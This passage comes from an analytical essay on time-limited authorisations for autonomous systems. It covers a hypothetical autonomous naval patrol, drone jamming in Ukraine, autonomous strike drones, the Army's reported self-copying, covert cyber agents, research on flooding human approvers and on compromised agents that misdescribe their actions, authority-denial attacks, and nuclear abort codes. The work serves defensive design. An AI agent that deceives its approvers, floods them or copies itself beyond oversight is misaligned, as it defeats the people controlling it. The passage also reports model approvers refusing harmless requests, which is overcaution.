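A determined jammer does not have a failure rate, so a more useful measure is how long he must keep jamming. If the commander sends each reconfirmation in the last ten minutes before expiry, ten minutes of jamming is enough. If the commander starts trying two hours before expiry, the jammer has to block the link for two hours, which gives the navy longer to find the transmitter. The commander could even send a new six-hour reconfirmation every ten minutes. The vessels would then have at least 5 hours and 50 minutes left when the jamming started, and the jammer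 would have to keep going for nearly all of that time.

But an enemy who blocked the ceasefire order would then gain nearly six hours of inspections. Reconfirming every ten minutes also means about 288 reconfirmations in 48 hours. No officer could reconsider the inspections each time, so a machine would sign the reconfirmations, and they would no longer show that anyone still wanted the inspections.

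### What the vessels do after a lapse

A strong enough jammer can always force a lapse, so what he gains depends on the lapse behaviour chosen. The table compares five choices for the patrol, assuming that "stop and inspect" has just lapsed.

| Lapse behaviour | What an enemy gains by forcing it | Harm if the objective was stale |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: vessels cease all work and drift | Ships pass unseen, and the vessels are easy to board or tow away | No unlawful inspections, but a drifting vessel may hit another ship or enter forbidden waters |
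| Hold: vessels keep their positions | Ships pass uninspected, and the enemy knows where every vessel will be | Small, unless the ceasefire requires the vessels to leave |
| Return: vessels sail to port | The area stays empty even after the jamming ends, and the route home may be predictable | Smallest, if the route and the port are still safe |
| Reduced task: vessels observe and record | Ships pass uninspected, but the navy has a record of them | Small, if the ceasefire allows observation |
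| Continue: vessels go on inspecting | Nothing while the objective is valid | Largest: inspections could go on until the patrol ends at hour 48 |

Fail Safe used "return", partly because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If vessels also return, and sail towards port for an hour before a reconfirmation gets through, they need another hour to get back, so the commander loses two hours of patrol for each hour of jamming after expiry.

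"Continue" is the only choice that gives a jammer no reason to attack a valid objective. It also means the expiry has no effect, because the vessels do the same thing whether or not anyone reconfirms the objective. Suspending inspections is better than continuing them when *sS* is greater than (1 − *s*)*I*, where *s* is the probability that a lapsed objective is stale, *S* is the harm from wrongful inspections and *I* is the harm from missed ones. If breaking the ceasefire is 20 times as bad as missing the inspections, the vessels should suspend them whenever *s* exceeds about 5 per cent.

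That probability depends on who is likely to be jamming, which the planner cannot infer from the silence alone. Suppose the commander puts the chance that a ceasefire has begun at 10 per cent. A faction that wants to wreck the ceasefire might jam half the time once it has begun and only a tenth of the time otherwise. A lapse would then mean a 36 per cent chance that the objective was stale, and suspension would be clearly right. A smuggler gains most from a lapse while inspections are still going on, so the two rates would be reversed. The chance would then be only about 2 per cent, and the vessels would do better to continue.

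A reduced task avoids having to guess whether the objective is still valid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that loses the authority to act on its own after a downgrade but may still analyse and recommend. The patrol's equivalent is "observe only", which is also what the commander would order after a ceasefire. This would be the right behaviour if the objective was stale. If it was still valid, the vessels would miss inspections but continue to gather information. A smuggler would still get his cargo past them, though the navy may be able to meet the ship in port.

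The designers also have to deal with work in progress when the objective lapses. If a boarding party is on a cargo ship at that point, the vessel cannot simply sail off. The controller could refuse to start any boarding that may outlast the objective. If a boarding takes up to an hour and reconfirmations arrive at the last minute, this rule would prevent new boardings for one hour in every six. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes a stricter rule for the gravest actions, under which the system would pause for a limited time before acting and abort unless it received authorisation. Minor, reversible actions, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without authorisation.

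### Contracting at once and recovering slowly

Once the jammer switches off, the vessels need a rule for getting their permissions back. Oktenli discusses this problem in his other article for the Modern War Institute, using the hypothetical example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It loses its link and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon tracks a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission at the first good reading, an enemy can determine when the weapon may fire by controlling the interference.

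Oktenli wants a weapon's permissions to shrink at once but return slowly. He would restore them only when good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. One clean camera frame should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones. He does not give a single waiting time, because a defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians. He also wants testers to jam a weapon and plot its permissions over time to see whether any return too early.

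Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create a sanctuary, an area where no weapon has permission to attack. He replies that keeping full permissions does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to set minimum permissions before the mission, so that a weapon no longer allowed to attack may still navigate, track a target, relay data or return. It should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed.

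Under this reply, an enemy who wants to blind the patrol gains little from jamming, because the vessels keep watching, but a smuggler who only wants to avoid inspection succeeds. The reply also assumes that jamming has damaged the evidence for an attack. If jamming only blocks a reconfirmation, the vessels may still see every ship clearly and lack only proof that the commander still wants the inspections. By Oktenli's own principle, they should then give up only the inspections.

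His proposal has little experimental support so far. Oktenli (2026) tested a drone design that adjusts its own authority in this way, but only in 250 simulated runs, so no real opponent was trying to exploit the recovery rule.

Pulsed jamming, which switches on and off, is harder to deal with than continuous jamming. Oktenli notes that it can be cheaper and harder to locate, and that it could make a weapon alternate between having and lacking permission. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), citing 1999 work by Hespanha and Morse, describes a similar fault in control engineering: a system that switches too quickly between several stable modes can become unstable as a whole, though it remains stable if it stays in each mode long enough on average. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a rule that the system reverses a decision only when the case for reversing it passes a set threshold.

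Headquarters sends the signed statements described earlier every ten minutes, and each remains valid for 15. Suppose the vessels suspend inspections when a statement expires and resume as soon as another arrives. An enemy who blocks every second statement would halt inspections for five minutes in every 20 and interrupt any boarding that takes longer than 15 minutes.

Now suppose the vessels recover slowly, resuming inspections only after they receive three statements in a row. The enemy can no longer switch permissions on and off, but he can create a permanent sanctuary with less jamming. If he blocks every third statement, inspections never resume. With immediate recovery, he would have to block every statement.

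After a lapse, it is better to let the vessels resume inspections as soon as they receive a valid signed reconfirmation with a fresh nonce. Waiting helps with a camera track, which may be good for a second by luck, but it adds nothing to the proof that a reconfirmation is genuine. Because each reconfirmation lasts six hours, the enemy then has to jam the link for hours again to cause another lapse. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) adopts a similar rule for software agents, which may act only if they can establish their authority at the moment of action and resume as soon as they can. Oktenli's slower rule is still right for the vessels' positions, because a valid reconfirmation does not prove that a vessel is inside its area if the jammer has also disrupted satellite navigation.

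### What jamming does in Ukraine

*Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) draws on meetings with 28 soldiers, officials and others in Kyiv in autumn 2025. The researchers report that electronic interference constantly brings down reconnaissance and strike drones in the war in Ukraine. A frontline operator told them that his side had lost 15 Mavics, small commercial reconnaissance drones, in one day. Satellite navigation has become so unreliable that users call GPS "dead" in contested areas. Any transmission can also give away a unit's position. The researchers did not visit the front or see classified data, so these are informed accounts, not measured loss rates.

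Russian forces seem to be much better at jamming signals than at imitating them, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. If that holds elsewhere, a commander should expect blocked reconfirmations more often than forged orders. The same article says that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, though the video links that pilots steer by remain vulnerable.

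Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, told Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, that "the vast majority, if not 99%" of military systems fail when an enemy jams GPS and communications. Shield AI sells an AI pilot that it says works without GPS or communications. Tseng gave no data for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with a fleet of small drones that has kept flying despite jamming.

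One response is to make the link harder to jam. The Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance drone from the company KrattWorks, looks for clear frequencies and can switch among six radio bands, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. Sweijs and colleagues note that the cable limits range, altitude and manoeuvre. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350. A cable would not suit a group of vessels that moves around for two days.

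The other response is to depend less on the link. Sweijs and colleagues call the degraded spectrum the "primary driver" of AI-enabled drones in Ukraine. They describe drones that navigate by comparing what they see with the terrain, and others that lock on to a target a person has already approved and fly the last stretch alone. According to Trench Art, this spread to short-range attack drones in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026.

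A report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that such guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (cited in DroneXL, 2026). A unit that used to need eight or nine drones for one target may now need one or two. The benefit also extends beyond single strikes. RSIS (2026) reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by mid-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, and Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains.

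A drone that flies on after losing its link has "continue" as its lapse behaviour. This does less harm here than it would on the patrol because the objective is a single target and the time is short. DroneXL gives the final stretch as 100 to 1,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, even the longer distance takes 50 seconds, so the objective has little time to become stale. If a civilian walks up to the target in those seconds, the operator cannot call the drone off, but nobody can call off a shell either. According to the KSE Institute (2026), military AI in Ukraine still mainly keeps a human in the loop.

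### Weapons that no order can reach

Some drones now choose the target themselves. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and it then picked its own target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

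According to Ukrainian officers and to specialists who examined the wreckage, the recovered drones had no antennas for remote control, and data on an onboard computer included terrain images and the kinds of object the system was to attack. If these accounts are right, no one could have recalled the drone after launch, whatever they learned about the people at the petrol station. Jamming seems to have pushed Russia toward such drones as well. Ukrainian intelligence believes that another Russian model, the V2U, navigates by camera because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite guidance unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

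Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer of autonomous drones, claims that ten drones cut their own link during a test, searched for targets and struck them without human input. The Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed.

A test in Sweden in January 2026 showed how little equipment this takes. A drone from BAE Systems' ALMA programme, with software from the start-up Scaleout, flew over a test range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. BAE's account omits the strike.

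The test is limited evidence about jamming because the drone stayed connected throughout. The drone completed the task without using the link, but no one tried to interfere with its navigation or mislead its camera. The mission also took less than 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, so it could not show how the system would handle an objective that changed on the way.

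Scaleout makes larger claims in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) for a demonstration with no operator and no network connection. It says the drone located targets to within one or two metres and could switch to a more valuable target in mid-flight without human approval. When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. It stores the time of the last sighting and its confidence in that sighting, which Scaleout presents as a basis for deciding whether to continue. These records can help show whether the target's last known position is out of date, but not whether the commander still wants the target destroyed. The article mentions no time limit on the mission, though one would be easy to add to the limits that people already set before launch.

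A later Scaleout test, also covered by Tom's Hardware, came closer to a reduced task. The company degraded and then cut the link to a computer in its network. The computer kept detecting and recording objects, and when the link returned it sent its backlog in order of importance, starting with a signal that it was still working. If the patrol vessels sent a similar report after a lapse, the commander could see what they had done in the meantime before deciding whether to let inspections resume.

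### Agents designed to stay silent

The US Army is planning AI agents that would communicate as little as possible even when nobody is jamming them. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes the programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, using contractor documents that The Intercept uncovered. The agents would enter an enemy's network, find targets and disable or delete them. In one scenario shown to vendors, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the network and makes a copy of itself to suit each one. The agents are to report back rarely, hide any messages they must send, and erase themselves when they have finished. The project page requires "minimal human oversight". In July 2026 the Army was still asking companies for proposals, and it is not known whether a working version exists.

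Reconfirmation every few hours would be risky for such an agent, since each contact could reveal it to the defenders. Its lapse behaviour could be to delete itself at a fixed time, which would need no message. The plan as reported instead has the agents delete themselves once their work is done, so an agent that never found its target would never delete itself.

A fixed end time would also be hard to enforce. Each patrol vessel has a separate controller, but an agent on an enemy's computer would have to rely on its own code to obey the limit, and goal drift or a fault could affect that code too. The agent would also have to read the time from a machine that the enemy runs. Experts told The Intercept that the agents might pass through civilian networks, such as those of a water utility, on the way to a target. If a ceasefire began after an agent had copied itself to several machines on those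 networks, the Army would have to reach every copy or wait for each one to detect that its end time had passed.

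## Stopping reconfirmation at its source

Jamming works only on a message that someone has already signed and sent. Before that, an officer must decide that the objective should continue, and an office or server must issue the reconfirmation. An enemy who overloads the officer or disables the office or server can make an objective lapse even while the radio link is working. The enemy can also plant false evidence so that the agent loses authority the commander still wants it to have.

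### Flooding the approver

Many AI agents ask a person for approval before a risky step, such as sending money or deleting files. An attacker who controls an agent can make it send one request after another. On the 48-hour patrol, the planner might send the commander dozens of boarding requests just before a reconfirmation is due. The commander may then overlook the reconfirmation and let the objective lapse, or approve a harmful boarding to clear the queue.

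Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how often harmful requests get through. They built ASU, a gateway that runs on a separate computer and holds each risky action until a person approves it on a phone. The gateway writes the description that the person reads, the phone signs it, and the gateway carries out only the action described. In a flooding test, a compromised agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. A program stood in for the person approving them. It read only the main fields and missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed, such as 20 per cent for a change to the name in an email address.

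Without limits on requests, the attack succeeded every time. ASU allows one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and locks an agent out after three refusals. With limits in place, the attack still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the default limits runs from 39 to 78 per cent.

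Limits help only partly because an approver who wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others, will accept at least one of *n* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of accepting one harmful request | At least one of 3 accepted | At least one of 30 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 26% |

The first row is close to the experimental results. Reducing the flood from 30 requests to 3 cuts the risk in that row by half, but an approver who makes fewer mistakes reduces it much further.

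Approvers make fewer mistakes when the agent does not write the description of its own action. In 609 test cases where the agent lied about what it was doing, the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time with the agent's description and 3 per cent with the gateway's. This result assumes that the approver compares the description with the original task. The gateway also displayed the agent's own explanation, marked as untrusted, and approvers who believed that explanation did no better than they did with the agent's description. On the patrol, the controller could write the requests from the recorded objective and the proposed action, leaving out the planner's explanation.

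Kodathala and colleagues did not measure how many genuine requests a flood delays. If the commander needs two minutes for each request, thirty false ones would delay a genuine one by an hour, whereas a lockout after three refusals would end the flood in six minutes. But the lockout also blocks the planner's genuine requests. If the planner has to ask for each reconfirmation, an attacker can force a lapse by making it send three bad requests. The limit of one pending request has a similar weakness, because an unanswered false request blocks a genuine one.

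The patrol can avoid this by keeping reconfirmations out of the planner's queue. The commander's own equipment can issue reminders on a fixed timetable, each with the text of the current order. If the controllers need to send a nonce first, they can use a separate allowance, since a nonce requires no decision from anyone. A flood could then delay boardings, but it could stop a reconfirmation only by distracting or exhausting the commander.

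Asking approvers fewer questions reduces the strain on them, but only if the system still asks the right ones. The researchers simulated approvers who became more careless with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62 per cent when it asked about nothing, and 31 per cent when it asked only about payment amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in that last case used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with how quickly the researchers assumed approvers would tire.

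Developers cannot count on existing software to limit floods of requests. The researchers were able to test this in seven agent frameworks, and none capped the number of pending requests. Five let an agent raise 20 in a single turn.

Some organisations pass approvals to a language model, which does not get tired. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models caught 30 per cent of the harmful requests when the agent described them and 98 per cent when the gateway did, but they refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests that the gateway described. If a model refused genuine reconfirmations at that rate, and nobody reviewed its refusals, a patrol with seven reconfirmations would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one lapse. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. Without those refusals,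 the rate would be about 2 per cent, which would still give a 13 per cent chance of a lapse. A model's refusal should therefore go to the commander for a decision before the objective expires.

### Planting evidence against the agent

An agent can lose its authority even when its commander reconfirms on time, if the system also requires current evidence that the agent is fit to act. Mehdi Shajari describes such a system in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. The person in charge sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and evidence such as test results and monitoring reports determines how much of that authority the agent may use. The evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions. For example, a trading agent's test results from a calm market are still genuine during a crash, but they no longer support letting it trade alone. The system reduces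 the agent's authority when the supporting evidence fails and can restore it, up to the ceiling, when the evidence returns.

Whenever the agent's authority changes, the system raises a version number called the *authority epoch*. Each action carries the epoch in which it was approved. In one of Shajari's examples, a trade approved in epoch 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. A check just before execution then rejects the trade, and the agent needs a new authorisation. The patrol's order numbers also invalidate old instructions, but they change only when the commander issues an order, whereas an epoch can change because of a sensor reading.

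Shajari tested the design on a trading agent with a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the evidence, the largest order allowed fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost permission to trade live. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, the software rejected an action from an earlier epoch before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which did not affect the evidence, left the epoch unchanged.

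An attacker can exploit this by making the evidence look bad. Shajari calls this an *authority-denial attack*, in which repeated false alarms shrink the agent's authority and cancel actions it already had permission to take. Suppose eight patrol vessels are each about to carry out an approved boarding, and someone plants a false report of a steering fault on vessel 4. If the planner's authority shrinks, the epoch changes and all eight approvals become invalid. Once the crew ashore has disproved the report, the commander has to approve all eight boardings again, so the attack also floods the commander with genuine requests. The attacker can then plant another false report.

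The system cannot ignore all reports of problems, because some will be true. Shajari proposes that a confirmed failure of a critical security check should reduce authority at once, while an ambiguous sign of odd behaviour should need support from another source or lead to a narrower response. Requiring two sources makes an attack harder, but the system will also miss more real faults. If two sensors each detect 90 per cent of real faults, independently of each other, requiring both to agree raises the share missed from 10 to 19 per cent.

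Shajari also suggests hysteresis and an audited recovery procedure. However, a slow recovery would let an attacker halt inspections with fewer false alarms, just as it helps an attacker who uses pulsed jamming. He adds that hysteresis must not delay the response to a confirmed critical failure, so it would not help against an attacker who could convincingly fake such a failure.

Another remedy is to keep a separate version number for each task or resource. The false report about vessel 4 would then cancel one boarding and leave the other seven in place. Shajari notes that the system would also have to track the authority for each vessel separately and link every approval to the right one.

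He has not built or tested any of these remedies. His tests cover one simulated trading domain, and he designed both the system and the scenarios. They assume the evidence is genuine and do not measure how much legitimate work false evidence would interrupt. It is therefore unknown how well the design would withstand an authority-denial attack.

### Starlink registration in Ukraine

In February 2026, Ukraine began requiring state registration for access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* reports that Ukraine did this after confirming that Russian forces were putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. Interfax-Ukraine reports that a speed limit on terminals came first. SpaceX then began deactivating terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with either the military platform DELTA or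 the government's online services portal, Diia (Kolomychenko, 2026).

DroneXL (2026) dates the cut-off to 5 February and reported the same day that Russian command had collapsed in several sectors. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff, who said that Russian communications had suffered and that attacks had decreased in some areas. This account is more cautious, but it comes from one side of the war.

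The requirement also cut off legitimate users. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* told owners to allow up to 48 hours after submitting their details. Some who had applied were still without service and could not check whether their terminal was on the list. The ministry then updated the list once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

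Civilians had to register in person at public service centres, where queues formed early in the morning. Most centres were running on alternative power because Russia had attacked the electricity grid. The strikes slowed the offices that granted access to the satellite link, but did not interfere with the link itself. The ministry does not suggest that Russia meant to disrupt registration.

Unlike reconfirmation, Starlink registration required owners to verify a terminal only once, according to UNN's *Starlink Whitelist*. An overloaded office therefore delayed new users but did not disconnect anyone already on the list. If every terminal had needed renewal every 30 days, with due dates spread evenly and owners renewing on the last day, closing the offices for a week would have cut off about 23 per cent of terminals.

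*Мінцифри оновило правила верифікації Starlink для громадян і бізнесу* (Черненко, 2026) reports that by July owners could also register at branches of two postal companies. Having more places to register makes the system less vulnerable to the loss of any one office, but it also gives an enemy more clerks to deceive or bribe. Limiting how many terminals each applicant can register reduces what the applicant can gain. Under the February rules, an individual could register one terminal without bringing it to the centre and up to three by showing them to the staff.

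### Backup issuers, delegates and longer expiry

The patrol's headquarters is a more attractive target than a Ukrainian registration office, because the approval it issues expires every six hours. An enemy could cut its power, disable its signing server or detain the commander. The navy could prepare by setting up a second issuer, delegating the power to reconfirm or making each approval last longer.

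A backup office with its own key can take over when headquarters fails. But the vessels must accept either key, so a thief needs to steal only one of the two. An enemy can also cut the connection between the offices. Suppose headquarters issues a ceasefire (order 13) at hour 20, but the backup does not hear of it and reconfirms "stop and inspect" (order 12) at hour 23. Each reconfirmation should name the order it extends, so that the backup does not reverse the ceasefire by mistake. A planner that has accepted order 13 would then reject an extension of order 12. If the enemy has also kept order 13 from the planner, though, the planner will accept the extension and inspections will continue.

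The backup's key must be registered before anyone needs it. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack called *enrollment squatting*, in which a compromised agent registers its own key in the name of an approver who has none and then approves its own actions. If the navy named a deputy as backup but never set up the deputy's key, an attacker could register one in the deputy's name. The researchers' gateway prevents this by requiring a one-time code, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register an approver's first key. Headquarters could register every backup's key before the patrol leaves port and accept no new keys while it is at sea.

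Delegation would let an officer on a nearby crewed ship extend the inspections if headquarters went silent. The officer would not need a link to shore, but might not know about the ceasefire without one. An enemy who disabled headquarters could then rely on a loyal officer to renew a stale objective. The commander can limit the damage by allowing only one six-hour extension.

A delegation also makes one careless decision more harmful. ASU lets an approver tick "allow similar", which permits later actions of the same kind within set limits. In one test, an attacker tried to use such a permission to send a message to a new recipient. Offering the option reduced the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero with the simulated approver that read the main fields. With an approver that accepted 30 per cent of requests unread, it raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless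 approval also covered later actions. The commander should therefore write the delegation before the patrol, when there is time to read it, rather than while handling many requests.

A longer expiry makes an outage less likely to cause a lapse, and it needs no extra people or keys. If the commander always reconfirms at the last moment, an outage of length *d* that begins at a random time causes a lapse with probability *d*/*T*, where *T* is the expiry and *d* < *T*. A three-hour outage would cause a lapse half the time with a six-hour expiry, and one time in eight with a 24-hour expiry. But the 24-hour expiry would raise the average length of a freeze attack from three hours to 12.

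Reconfirming earlier is a better way to cover a short outage. If the commander keeps the six-hour expiry but reconfirms every three hours, the vessels have at least three hours left when an outage begins, so they can outlast one of up to three hours. The average freeze rises only to four and a half hours. The commander must sign 14 reconfirmations instead of seven, and a longer outage may still require a backup or a delegate.

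## The dispute over abort codes for nuclear missiles

American officers, scientists and politicians have argued for decades about a similar channel for nuclear missiles. A radio receiver on each missile would let the president destroy it in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. But an enemy who learned the code could destroy missiles the president meant to launch.

### Strategic Air Command's refusal

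Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile leaves its course. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to fit the same device to operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. It also cites the book for the view of General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, that enemy agents could use any recall or self-destruct mechanism to "dud" the weapon.

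SAC's Fail Safe bombers turned back unless they received a "go" word. The National Security Archive points out that SAC could have no such control over intercontinental missiles. A missile that receives no signal continues to its target.

The Air Force planned for the danger of an unintended launch. On 10 January 1984, a faulty guidance computer signalled that a Minuteman III missile with three warheads was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to hold the missile in, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk.

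### Frankel's five steps

Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to show in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the command's fear could be addressed by technical means. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement already required the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any of their own nuclear weapons involved in an accident. Yet he searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and found no official study of how to do this in flight.

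His system has five steps:

1. **Detect the launch.** Radar, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites would detect a ballistic missile. A cruise missile gives off too little heat for the satellites, so it would carry a small transmitter to announce its own launch, with a delay to avoid revealing where it came from.
2. **Inform the control centre.** The report would go to a centre near the missile field, or to one higher in the chain of command.
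3. **Decide.** Only someone with the authority to launch could declare a launch unauthorised. Below that level, different people would handle launching and destroying. If the president passed launch authority down to a lower commander, the authority to destroy would go with it.
4. **Send the code.** Satellites would relay a secret number to the missile, which would compare it with its own copy. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be powerful enough.
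5. **Inform the threatened country.** It would receive the missile's time of launch, position and path, so that it could watch the destruction for itself.

The missile must be stopped in a way that convinces the other side. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest, but the threatened country would still see it approaching and might retaliate. That country might also suspect that an ordinary explosion was a trick that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, which satellites could confirm from its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards empty ocean and climb until radar detected it.

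All this has to happen quickly. Frankel allowed ten minutes to send 50 codes, or about 12 seconds for each. Allen and Levin estimated that a missile would take about 30 minutes to reach Russia from a silo in the United States and about 15 from a submarine. If several submarines fired a total of 50 missiles without authority, officials would have about five minutes to detect the launches and decide whether to send the codes. Missiles from submarines near Russia could hit their targets within ten minutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), so officials would have no time to decide if they had to send all 50 codes.

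### Guessing, eavesdropping and spying

An enemy could try to guess the code. Frankel's example is a string of 32 ones and zeros, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of success is

100 / 2³² ≈ 0.000000023,

or about 2 in 100 million. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos. An enemy with 100 guesses at each would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying even one. This security depends on the limit, since Frankel accepts that a computer could otherwise broadcast guesses until it found the right one.

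The limit would also let someone use up the attempts with wrong codes, after which the missile would reject the real one. That matters less for a missile than for the patrol. After an unauthorised launch, the target country probably has the best chance to interfere, and it wants the abort to succeed. Only an accomplice of the person who fired the missile, or someone else who wanted a war, would gain by blocking the abort.

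Eavesdropping gives an attacker no better chance of learning a code than guessing does. The missile field encrypts each new code with a random key that it uses only once, and only the control centre has another copy of that key. Each code is a random number, so intercepting one reveals nothing about the others. Changing the codes frequently also limits how long a stolen one is useful.

Spies are a more serious threat. A spy at one missile field could steal the codes for only a small part of the force, but an office higher up might hold the codes for most of it. Frankel proposes storing the codes in separate places and splitting each one, so that a thief needs several pieces, much as in threshold signing. Launch codes can't be stored this way, because the president must be able to reach them during an attack. An accidental launch would more likely happen while communications still worked,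 but officials would have to assemble the pieces while the missile was in the air.

A digital signature would remove one of these weaknesses because the missile would carry a public key instead of a copy of the secret number.

### The one-way disable code

Frankel admitted that no precaution could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

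Frankel's solution was a second code, the *disable code*, which would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. The receiver would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre would send the disable code, either before the launch order went out or after the launch. A stolen destruct code would then be useless, and nobody could switch the receiver on again by radio.

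Whether this works depends on who holds the disable code.

| Holder of the disable code | If the launch is unauthorised | If the launch is authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The launch crew | A rogue crew can switch off the receiver, and nobody can then stop the missile | The crew can protect the missile at once |
| A separate officer at the same base | A rogue crew needs the officer's help, or a way to steal the code | The missile is protected if the officer is alive and willing |
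| Only the top of the chain of command | The control centre can still destroy the missile | The missile stays exposed if an attack cuts off the people at the top |

Frankel preferred to keep the disable codes at the top of the chain of command, even if launch codes had gone to lower commanders. The control centre could then destroy a weapon that a lower commander fired through a misunderstanding. But a president delegates launch authority because an attack might kill or isolate the leadership. If that happened, the lower commanders could launch lawfully and nobody could send the disable code. An enemy who had stolen the codes could destroy those missiles, as SAC had feared.

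A rogue crew without the disable code might still sabotage the receiver before launch. Frankel's control centre would test each receiver periodically, so it would detect the damage if a test came before the launch. But a submarine on patrol could not answer these tests without transmitting, which would give away its position.

The disable code also conflicts with one of the main benefits Frankel claims for the channel. Under a policy called *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. An abort channel would give its leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was true. Frankel therefore says the control centre should not send the disable code after such a launch. But if the warning was true, the enemy would have the same 20 minutes to use stolen codes against receivers that were still on. The president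 therefore cannot keep the option to change course and also have Bundy's assurance of no risk.

In *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the RAND analyst David Mosher (2004) distinguishes launches by a rogue commander or terrorist, launches caused by a technical or training accident, and deliberate launches based on false information. After a rogue or accidental launch, the disable code does no harm as long as it stays with people who would not send it. After a launch based on false information, those same people believe they are under attack and may send the code too soon. False warnings do happen. Allen and Levin recall the night in 1983 when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If he had believed it and his superiors had launched, they would have learned of the mistake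 within minutes and had no way to undo it.

A president who could cancel a launch might also be more willing to order one. Frankel considers whether a leader would "play chicken" with missiles in the air, but thinks this unrealistic given the previous 40 years. Suppose the abort channel stops a fraction *a* of the missiles launched on false warnings. Fewer missiles then reach their targets unless such launches become at least 1/(1 − *a*) times as common. If the channel stops 90 per cent, they would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. This calculation leaves out the danger that the other side may retaliate before it learns of the abort.

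### The cost in reliability

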